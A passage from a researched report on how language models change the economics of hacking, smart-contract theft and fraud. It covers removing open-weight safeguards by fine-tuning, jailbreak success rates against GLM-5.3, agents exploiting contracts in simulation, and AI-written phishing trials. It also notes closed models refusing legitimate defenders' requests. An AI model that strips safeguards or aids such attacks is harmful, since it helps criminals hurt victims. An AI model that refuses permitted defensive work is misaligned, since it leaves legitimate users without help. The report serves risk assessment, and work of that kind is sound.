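A user who has a model's weights can continue training it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about making models resist such changes, and concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at best make harmful changes so laborious that few people bother. Filters that run alongside the model offer even less protection, because a user can switch them off.

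Data filtering is among the more promising approaches because attackers can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. A model acquires most of its core knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and developers find it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological weapons. They conclude that filtering out a whole science or engineering domain can give lasting protection. Filtering for very narrow scientific topics, or for simple tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful questions, does not seem to last. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective.

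They leave hacking as an open question because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A developer who removed the whole domain would also remove much of what makes a model useful for securing software, and perhaps for writing it. Even careful filters make mistakes. One method in the review needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model, but it threw out many harmless documents. Another question in the review is whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Moonshot's result suggests that hacking abilities can, although it is imperfect evidence because the filtering came late.

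Moonshot applied its cuts after pretraining, so K3.1 Pro should be easier to restore than a model that had never seen the material. No published experiment seems to have measured how much further training would bring back the missing 9.5 points. The model's size makes that training harder. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model as large as Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips before any training began, which rules out anything close to the eight hours on one chip that the Princeton work used. Smaller open models don't have this problem. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, as well as some variants made specifically for malicious tasks. The criminal-branded models sold online are built from models like these.

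### How far open models trail closed ones

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October 2026 that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The estimate uses the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as an aggregate measure of capability. The lag is the time since the best closed model had the same score as the current best open model, which was GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months across all subjects from January to May, so open models may be further behind in cybersecurity than in general.

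AISI got a similar result by running the models itself. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found the two models comparable in its own tests. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured open-weight models as six to ten months behind the frontier.

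A third estimate, from Lyptus Research, used 291 tasks and put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement between the estimates is reassuring because *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the general gap between open and closed models by almost half. AISI used its own tasks and networks, so its estimate is probably less affected by this problem. Its estimate could also be too high, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

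A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability. If closed models suddenly improve, an open model from just before the leap is only slightly behind by date but may fail at tasks the new models do easily. Closed models made such a leap in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict when open models would follow. Kimi K3.1 Pro's December result suggests that open models took about half a year. AISI now says that the gap has broadly held while open models have become more capable.

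Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who can tolerate frequent failures might reasonably prefer the weaker model.

### The dispute over releasing weights

In September, Anthropic set out its objections to GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that the model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,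 had also warned in August about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

Both companies sell access to closed models and compete with Z.ai, so they have a commercial reason to object, but independent evidence supports their concern. Epoch AI found that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working exploits after the fixes became public but before users received them.

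The comparison of safeguards is the weaker part of Anthropic's case. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so stricter ones would have protected people only from users who didn't remove them. If GLM-5.3 is too dangerous to release with weak safeguards, it is probably too dangerous to release for download at all. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

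Z.ai also gave selected partners early access, but it published the weights two weeks later. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of leaving them to a few closed providers. Maier writes that Moonshot makes a similar case, arguing that open models help teams check old code that seldom gets a security review, and that it is better for such abilities to spread gradually. An organisation can also run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential files to anyone. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 as well.

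Closed models sometimes refuse to help the people their safeguards are meant to protect. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing open models, turned to an open model after a closed one refused its request. A request to analyse an attack can look much the same whether it comes from the victim or the attacker, so a filter that checks only the text can't reliably tell them apart. Security companies can register with Anthropic or OpenAI for fuller access, but a small firm in the middle of an attack may not have registered beforehand.

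Restricting closed models still matters if defenders use the months before open models catch up, although Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already come so close that the restrictions no longer mattered much. Finding 10,000 flaws early is valuable if someone repairs them and users install the repairs before an open model can find the same flaws. The Firefox result shows how an attacker can profit when users are slow to install repairs, and a two-week postponement like Z.ai's gives users very little extra time.

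Neither side's proposals would do much to reduce fraud, the largest source of reported losses. A model learns to write convincing messages from ordinary letters, conversations and advertisements, and a developer could not filter those out and still produce a working language model.

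## What attacks cost and what they could earn

Criminals who can download a capable model still have to earn more from an attack than they spend on it. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models would change both the cost of attacks and the income from them. They experimented with models from early 2025 and thought most of the attacks they tried would lose money. Later studies of theft from cryptocurrency programs found larger sums, but estimating profit from those sums takes some care.

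### Breadth, precision and the price of labour

Carlini and colleagues adapted a simple formula from earlier work on ransomware:

value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Profit per exploit is what the attacker makes from each victim after paying to turn the access into money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert needs $1,000 worth of time to find and exploit a flaw in a small program. The program has 1,000 users, and a criminal could make 50 cents from each, or $500 in total. The attack would lose $500, so nobody bothers. If a model could do the expert's work for $100, the same attack would make a profit of $400.

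An expert has to spend time understanding a program whether it has a thousand users or a million. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software, where they can spread the cost of that work over many victims, even though its makers protect it better. Labour also limits what attackers do with each victim. A victim's emails may contain a secret they would pay a lot to protect, but finding it could take a day of reading. Ransomware gangs lock victims' files instead, because almost everyone wants their files back.

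Attackers have had to choose between crude attacks on many people and precise attacks on a few, much as Herley's distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks implies. Carlini and colleagues expected models to ease this trade-off by making it affordable to study each victim and each obscure program. They had in mind a competent criminal group with limited money and staff. They thought state hackers already had the people they needed and would gain little from the models of the time.

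They also argued that a model's mistakes matter less in crime than in most work. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a nonexistent flaw, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. This estimate is reasonable for flaws an attacker can test in private, but the formula doesn't account for failures that alert a company's defenders.

### Searching half a million emails

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company. The collection stood in for mailboxes that a criminal had already stolen. The researchers compared language models with a Google tool that companies use to find confidential data in their own files.

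The older tool found slightly more than 300 passwords with a precision just below 70%, so about three in ten of the items it flagged were not passwords. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%. Processing the whole collection cost $1.50 with the older tool and about $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models.

The model is worth the extra money if the roughly 300 additional passwords it finds are worth more than their additional cost of 20 to 33 cents each. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even value somewhat higher, at $0.40 per password, and at $4.48 per credit card number. Their calculation assumes that a person can remove the false finds for free, which favours the older tool. A criminal checking by hand would go through about 1.4 items for each real password with that tool, and 1.05 with the model.

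These break-even values show when a thief who already has the emails would profit more from using the model than the older tool, but not whether stealing the emails is profitable. Enron's staff emailed passwords far more often than people do now, so a modern mailbox would probably yield fewer.

The advantage was larger in some other languages. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the documents, the older tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. A gang using the model would not need a separate tool for each country.

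A search for blackmail material needed a stronger model. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model combined hints from many messages and correctly identified one employee who was having an affair with a coworker. No other model they tried did this reliably. Running it on the whole email collection would have cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot for an attacker to spend on one secret without knowing whether the victim would pay to keep it.

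Searching images was also expensive. At about one cent per image, searching a million images from the web cost around $10,000 and found 12 with sensitive financial information, or more than $800 per image found.

Carlini and colleagues then tested whether a model could find flaws in software too obscure for human attackers to bother with. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. Human reviewers confirmed 19, three of them severe. The run cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 for reports of similar flaws, so the researchers thought it very unlikely that attacking such small programs would be profitable.

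The $270 also leaves out the cost of having people check the reports. If each check took an hour at $50 an hour (both figures are invented), checking would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that all their attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now". They expected that to change as models became cheaper, citing estimates that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years.

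### What 2026 prices change

A criminal who needs only last year's level of ability can often get it for much less than it used to cost. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten combinations of model and scaffolding on the same set of thefts from cryptocurrency programs. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 37.4% at $3.51 per case. By June, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37, about a tenth of the price. The best models, however, have not become steadily cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $3 per million input tokens in the 2025 experiments, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8.

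If searching emails had become cheaper by the same factor, the Enron password search would now cost $6 to $10, and the model would be more profitable than the older tool if a password were worth two or three cents. If the blackmail search originally cost $3,000, it would now cost $300, or $2 per employee. These are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, but they suggest that a gang could afford to have a model read every mailbox it has stolen.

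The "for now" in the 2025 verdict therefore probably no longer applies to the model's cost, but it may still apply to the crime as a whole. Carlini and colleagues never measured how many victims would pay, and criminals earn nothing from a secret if its owner refuses. Cheaper reading mainly helps criminals who already know how to collect payment.

Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same job. In a December 2025 study with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues compared four generations of Claude models on theft from cryptocurrency programs. The median number of tokens per successful exploit had fallen by about 70%, so the same budget bought 3.4 times as many successes as six months earlier.

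### Simulated theft from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program, stored on a shared public ledger called a blockchain, that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to its code. A flaw in the code can let an outsider withdraw other people's money. In November 2025, a thief used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies.

Smart contracts suit this kind of research because researchers can measure directly what a break-in is worth. They copy the blockchain as it stood on a certain day, let an agent attack the copy, and count the money it takes. A criminal can rehearse on a copy in the same way, so the benefit of repeated attempts carries over to real theft much better than it does in attacks on a company's network.

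*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, an early system of this kind. Its scaffolding lets a model read a contract's code, try an attack on a copy and use the result to revise the attack. Gervais and Zhou tested six models twice on each of 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. The 432 runs cost $335. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the contracts, and the best attacks would have taken $9.33 million in total, including $8.59 million from a single contract.

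Xiao and colleagues tested ten models on a larger set of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulation. Because the models might have read about the older thefts during training, the researchers also looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Three models exploited 19 of those contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 13 successes out of 20 and $3.7 million. Nearly all of that, $3.5 million, came from one contract. GPT-5 took only $1.12 million from the same contract because it drained fewer of the places where the flaw applied.

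Anthropic repeated the test with newer models in May 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 contracts whose thefts became public after January 1. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than any other model tested. The paper estimates that simulated revenue had recently been doubling every 0.7 months. That rate is fragile because, with so few contracts, exploiting one additional valuable contract can add millions of dollars, but the results leave little doubt that the models improved.

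Huang and colleagues give the most recent figures that include costs. On 200 cases, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at $2.39 per case, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37. The agents received the type of flaw and the faulty part of the code, so the figures leave out the work of finding the flaw. The totals again depend on a few big contracts. GPT-5.4 had almost the same average score as GPT-5.5 (43.3% compared with 43.7%) but took only $25.3 million.

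| Study | Contracts | Already robbed? | Simulated revenue | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou, six models | 36 | Yes | $9.33 million | $335 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ten models | 405 | Yes | $550.1 million | Not reported |
| Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 | 2,849 | No | $3,694 | $3,476 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview | 12 | Yes | $35 million | Not reported |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 200 | Yes | $57.4 million | $478 |
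| Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | Yes | $44.7 million | $74 |

The totals for robbed contracts should not be added together, because these studies draw heavily on the same public archive of past thefts.

In February 2026, OpenAI and two partners reported that the best agent on their benchmark, EVMbench, exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. Agents did much worse in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), which tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after all the models used had been released. The best agent recognised 65% of the flaws, but no agent produced a complete exploit for any of the thefts.

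A stronger model only partly explains Mythos Preview's success two months later, because Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts despite being older than several of the models Peng and colleagues used. Anthropic also gave its agents more help. It allowed eight attempts, supplied details about the contract and, in the December version, provided a million units of cryptocurrency to work with. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and prepare the necessary tokens themselves. A competent gang could build scaffolding to do much of that, but a beginner with a chatbot probably could not.

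### A search that barely paid for itself

Only one row of the table comes close to measuring profit. In the other rows, the researchers chose contracts that thieves had already robbed. A real criminal also has to pay to search contracts that turn out to be secure. Xiao and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on the economic harm such agents could do. That may be fair as a measure of ability, but a criminal could earn less than these results suggest.

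To estimate profit, researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. They chose these from more than nine million contracts, keeping only tokens that were being traded, had public code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Both agents found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract, leaving a net gain of $218, or $109 per exploit.

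Timing could have changed that result a great deal. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak in June. Rivals could also have changed it. An anonymous hacker rescued the money from one contract and returned it to the owners, and a thief took about $1,000 from the other four days after the agent found the flaw. If other people had exploited the flaws first half the time, the expected revenue would have been $1,847 and the search would have lost $1,629.

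At DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $0.37 per case, the same search would have cost $1,054 and made about $800 even after losing half the thefts. This assumes that the cheaper model would have found the same flaws and could have worked without the hints Huang and colleagues gave it. Nobody seems to have tested either assumption.

### Costs beyond the model

Xiao and colleagues count only model usage fees as costs. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge leaving out the cost of infrastructure and of people to check the results. None of the smart-contract studies puts a price on laundering the proceeds or on the risk of arrest.

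The following example shows how much such costs could matter. All the numbers are invented, but the first figure and the number of flaws are close to those in the GPT-5 search.

| Item | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Model: 3,000 contracts at $1 each | $3,000 |
| Infrastructure: servers, data services and fees | $500 |
| Labour: checking results and preparing thefts | $1,500 |
| Arrest: a 1% chance of a loss worth $200,000 | $2,000 |
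| **Total cost** | **$7,000** |
| Exploitable flaws found | 2 |
| Thefts that succeed, after failures and lost races | 1 |
| Share of the money left after laundering | 70% |

Counting only the model, each of the two flaws would have to yield $1,500 for the criminal to break even. With the other costs included, the one successful theft has to bring in V dollars, where

0.70 × V = $7,000

so V is $10,000, nearly seven times as much. A theft worth $1,847, the average in the GPT-5 search, would lose about $5,700. A theft worth $49,000 would make about $27,000. That is the median profit of the real thieves in Huang and colleagues' collection, but the collection contains only attacks that worked and became public. Contracts holding that much money probably also attract more auditors and more rival thieves.

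If the model's price fell by 90%, the break-even theft would fall only from $10,000 to about $6,100, because the other costs would stay the same. If the model's price didn't change but the chance of arrest rose from 1% to 5%, the break-even theft would rise to about $21,400. A thief who lives where the police won't act could leave out the cost of arrest and break even at about $7,100 with the model at its original price, which is almost as large a reduction as the 90% price cut would bring.

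A model can take over some of the labour, including checking its own results on a copy of the blockchain. It could not do the same for browser extensions in 2025, because a check might require real social media accounts. A better exploit does little to reduce the cost of laundering or the risk of arrest, since both depend on other people.

### Whether defenders can search first

Defenders can buy the same models at the same price, so they might find the flaws before criminals do. Gervais and Zhou examined this as a race between a thief and an outside researcher who reports flaws for a reward, known as a bug bounty. If both use the same tool and each has an even chance of finding a flaw first, the expected gain per contract searched is

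thief: ρV/2 − c

bounty hunter: ρbV/2 − c

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is the amount a thief could take, c is the cost of searching one contract, and b is the bounty as a share of V. With one flawed contract in 1,000, a search cost of $3 and a bounty of 10%, the thief breaks even when V is $6,000 and the bounty hunter when it is $60,000. The gap grows as both spend their earnings on more searches, since a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 searches and a $10,000 bounty for about 3,300.

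This disadvantage comes from the size of the bounty, so it does not apply to a contract's owner, who could lose the whole amount. An owner can also search before publishing the contract, which avoids a race with thieves. With the same numbers, the $3 search is then worth running whenever the contract will hold more than $3,000. The objection that defenders can search first is therefore right for careful owners, who are in a better position than the thief.

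Many owners are less careful, or cannot be reached. When Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two flawed contracts, one did not reply and they found no way to contact the other. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the browser extensions and heard back from one developer. Defenders are also least likely to be looking at obscure software, where cheap models add most to what attackers can profitably search.

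Finding a flaw also doesn't mean it can be repaired. In 388 of the 541 past thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, the owner could not replace the contract's code. Even where Huang and colleagues could test repairs, the best agents produced a working one in fewer than a quarter of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but its repairs nearly always broke the contract for legitimate users too.

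A search can also miss flaws. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the best agent detected 47.5% of EVMbench's flaws. A thief with the same model would miss many of the same flaws, but next year's model may find some of them, so owners have to repeat the search for as long as the contract holds money. Gervais and Zhou estimated from past thefts that starting a week after a flaw appeared, instead of immediately, cut their best model's chance of producing an exploit before the real attack from 46.5% to 21%.

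Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, but Cheng and colleagues expected similarly capable models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. That is enough time to fix some important programs, but not the many small ones that nobody maintains.

For stolen data, the defender's search is simpler. A company could run the Enron password search on its own mailboxes for about what a thief would pay, then delete the messages it found and change the passwords. It would only have to finish before a break-in, rather than find a flaw before anyone else did. It could do much less about employees' private secrets, because few employees would want their employer to search for those.

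## Whether chatbots help fraudsters more than a web search does

Fraud depends more on persuading people than on hacking, so hacking tests and simulated thefts are a poor guide to it. In February 2026, AISI published a large test of how much language models help with fraud, and concluded that standard models add little to what a web search provides. Experiments in which people received AI-written messages give more reason for concern, as do the records of real scams.

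### How AISI built its test

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers three crimes, chosen with the help of police and policy experts. In a romance scam, the criminal builds a relationship with someone on a dating site and then asks for money. In CEO impersonation, the criminal poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer funds or reveal information. In identity theft, the criminal uses another person's data, often to take over their accounts.

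The researchers divided each crime into six stages: planning, gathering information about the target, creating false identities or documents, dealing with the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. They gave the model a question and a follow-up at each stage, so a full test had 12 prompts. The prompts were the same whatever the model answered. The researchers wrote versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them and an organised group. One set of prompts stated a criminal purpose, and a matching set asked for the same information without stating one.

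Experts reviewed the scenarios and prompts in workshops and helped write two scoring scales, each from 1 to 6. Actionability measures how close an answer comes to material a fraudster could use. Information access measures what the answer adds to a web search. On both scales, 1 is a refusal. On information access, 2 is roughly what a basic search would find, 3 is information organised more efficiently than a person could manage by hand, and 4 is detailed guidance that includes troubleshooting.

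The web-search baseline is therefore part of the scale. The experts judged from experience what a search would turn up, and nobody was asked to plan a fraud with a search engine for comparison. Experts know what to search for, so they may overestimate what a beginner would find. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a measured baseline would strengthen their conclusions. GPT-4.1 then applied the scales to the chatbots' answers. On information access, it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but on actionability it did somewhat worse.

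The test covered 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, all from 2025 or earlier, in more than 20,000 combinations of prompt and settings.

### What the scores show

The table gives the share of answers in each range. The middle row is 100% minus the published figures in the other two rows.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: refusal, or generic information | 88.5% | 67.5% |
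| 3: a draft that needs work, or information better organised than a manual search | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4–6: material ready to use, or detailed guidance | 5.6% | 7.5% |

AISI's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that the models offer limited practical help. This fits the first column, but the second is less reassuring because almost a third of the answers scored 3 or more, which means they beat the search baseline, at least by saving time.

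The top row also combines results from models that refused to help and models that were unable to. Open-weight models with their safeguards removed gave substantially more help, which suggests that refusals explain part of the low scores. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher, so new releases will not necessarily make the result outdated, provided that safeguards keep up. But a fraudster would choose the most helpful model available, and an average over 14 models is a poor guide to how much that model would help.

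Models gave more help when the prompt did not mention a crime, scoring an average of 1.2 points higher on information access. The gap was widest for identity theft, the most technical scenario. Requests for help with tasks used in romance scams and CEO impersonation are harder to classify, because a friendly message or a note from a manager looks much the same whether or not the sender is honest. The supposed criminal's skill level made little difference to the answers.

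AISI tested only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. It also scored the advice that chatbots gave the criminal, but did not test whether anyone would believe the messages.

### Trials on people

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked a link. Each person received up to three emails, so the success rate per email was lower, at 4.5% (12 clicks from 268 emails). The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the result shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by people.

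An earlier experiment did have comparison groups. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, studied spear phishing, which uses details about the recipient to make a message believable. They divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. The first group received an ordinary scam email, and the second received an email written by human experts. The third received emails from software that looked up each person online and wrote an individual message. The fourth received emails from the same software, but a person could correct them.

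The automated emails and the experts' email both had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for the ordinary scam. Each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changed the rate by about four percentage points. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied, which made them easier to look up and perhaps more likely to click.

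The cost difference was more striking. A person took about 34 minutes to research and write an email, while the software did it for about four cents. For 1,000 targets, that is about 560 hours of work compared with $40. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences. The trial measured clicks, not money, so the estimate depends on assumptions about what a click is worth. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in June 2026, gives the same figures, but they describe models from 2024.

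*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial, found lower click rates. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They ran the models on their own computers, as a criminal might to avoid account monitoring.

| Type of email | Clicked, 2024 trial | Clicked, 2026 trial |
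|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | – |
| Written by an expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The figures in the last row are not directly comparable, because in 2024 the experts wrote one email for their whole group, whereas in 2026 a researcher wrote a separate email to each of 100 people. The university had also warned its staff that phishing tests were coming, which probably lowered every figure in the last column. But its spam filter let all the emails through, which a criminal could not count on.

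Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but part of that increase comes from differences between the employees who received each kind of email. Only employees with information about them online could get a personalised email, while most generic emails went to employees without any. Employees with public information also clicked more on generic emails, at rates of about 7% for the AI-written one and 5% for the human-written one, averaged across the study's subgroups. Among employees with public information, personalisation therefore raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. This estimate is rough because those comparison groups had only about 300 people each.

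The human expert was far more persuasive than the software but far slower. At seven minutes an email, 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes and produced 24 clicks. The software produced 330 clicks from 3,310 emails on a budget of about $150. To match that at their own success rate, the expert would have to write about 1,360 emails, which would take 159 hours. The expert would have to work for less than a dollar an hour to compete on price, although this comparison leaves out the time needed to build the software.

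More information about an employee did not always make the software's emails more effective. Employees with the most information online clicked on only 6.3% of its personalised emails, compared with about 12% for everyone else. One possible reason is that the model's summaries were less faithful to their sources when it had more to summarise. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 American workers and found results that fit this explanation. The odds of a participant saying they would click rose by 28% with each added level of detail about their job, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. Participants knew the emails were simulated, and they may act differently at work.

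### A week of conversation

A romance scam can take months, while a scam email needs only one click from the victim. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which a supposed friend or lover persuades the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them survivors of trafficking.

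In one scam division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% of the workers found victims and kept up conversations with them, following scripts. Once a victim trusted them, they handed the conversation to senior staff, who took the money. All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam. They said trafficked workers still cost less than using a model through its developer's paid service. Model prices for a given level of ability have fallen since then, so this may have changed.

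Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the workers' job by having 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was a language model agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the agent and four (18%) for the human.

The difference is large but is based on six people. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and probably had less skill and motivation than real scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The trial does show that a model from early 2025 could keep up a believable friendship for a week, which is the most labour-intensive part of the scam.

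### Scams with language models in 2026

Real operations have started to automate some of this work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that offered Indonesian men a fake dating service. A chatbot first talked to people who responded to advertisements, and human workers using ChatGPT later pressed them for payments. The scammers' messages suggest they handled hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. A second group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

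In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reported on another Cambodian network, which ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate conversations and do office work such as recording employees' debts and fines. The network may have contacted hundreds of people. The scammers referred to victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this, and the network's total takings are unknown. Both cases fit a pattern OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025): criminals were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it.

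National figures are larger but hard to interpret. Chowdhury (2026), in *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*, gives that total for 2025, equal to about 7% of the investment fraud losses reported to the FBI. Sohail (2026), in *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals*, puts American losses to all AI-assisted scams at close to $1 billion. Many victims cannot tell whether a model wrote the messages, so such totals probably miss many cases. The totals also include money that victims would have lost to scammers without AI. Many scams of every kind go unreported. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported losses, but cites estimates of over $500 billion a year.

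### Knowledge and labour

AISI's finding and the evidence from scams are compatible because a model can help a criminal in two ways. It can provide knowledge that is hard to find, or labour that the criminal would otherwise have to do or pay for. AISI mainly measured knowledge. The scam operations in Southeast Asia already have scripts, training courses and managers who know what works, so a chatbot's advice on running a romance scam would add little. They need thousands of hours of attentive conversation in languages their workers may not speak.

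A test of the information a model gives cannot measure how much of a fraudster's work it can do. An answer gets the same score whether the model could do the work for one victim or for 10,000, and a 12-prompt test cannot show whether the model would still reply patiently and consistently after three weeks. In Herley's terms, the model turns part of a non-scalable attack into a scalable one. That can make fraud more profitable even if each message is less persuasive than an expert's, as it was in the German trial.

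AISI's result is most reassuring about beginners who need to be taught how to commit fraud. It is much less reassuring about organised groups, or about beginners who already have a script but no staff. A test of how much labour a model saves would give two groups the same time and money, one with a model and one with only a search engine, and count how many volunteers each persuaded. Nobody seems to have done this for a long scam. The German trial comes closest, but only for a single email.

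Defenders can save labour too. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be more than one in ten, which would be too high for a working inbox. Long scams are harder to detect because most of the conversation is harmless. Gressel and colleagues tried three widely used content filters on romance-scam conversations, and none of the filters flagged any of them.

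Fraudsters who use chatbots to make conversation cheaper still have to find victims and collect their money. OpenAI thought the fake dating service got its victims more through targeted advertising than through AI-written text. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling the final payments, because the insiders they interviewed considered that stage too critical to automate. Banks can also block payments. One volunteer who clicked in the California study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

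## Extortion and theft carried out with commercial coding agents

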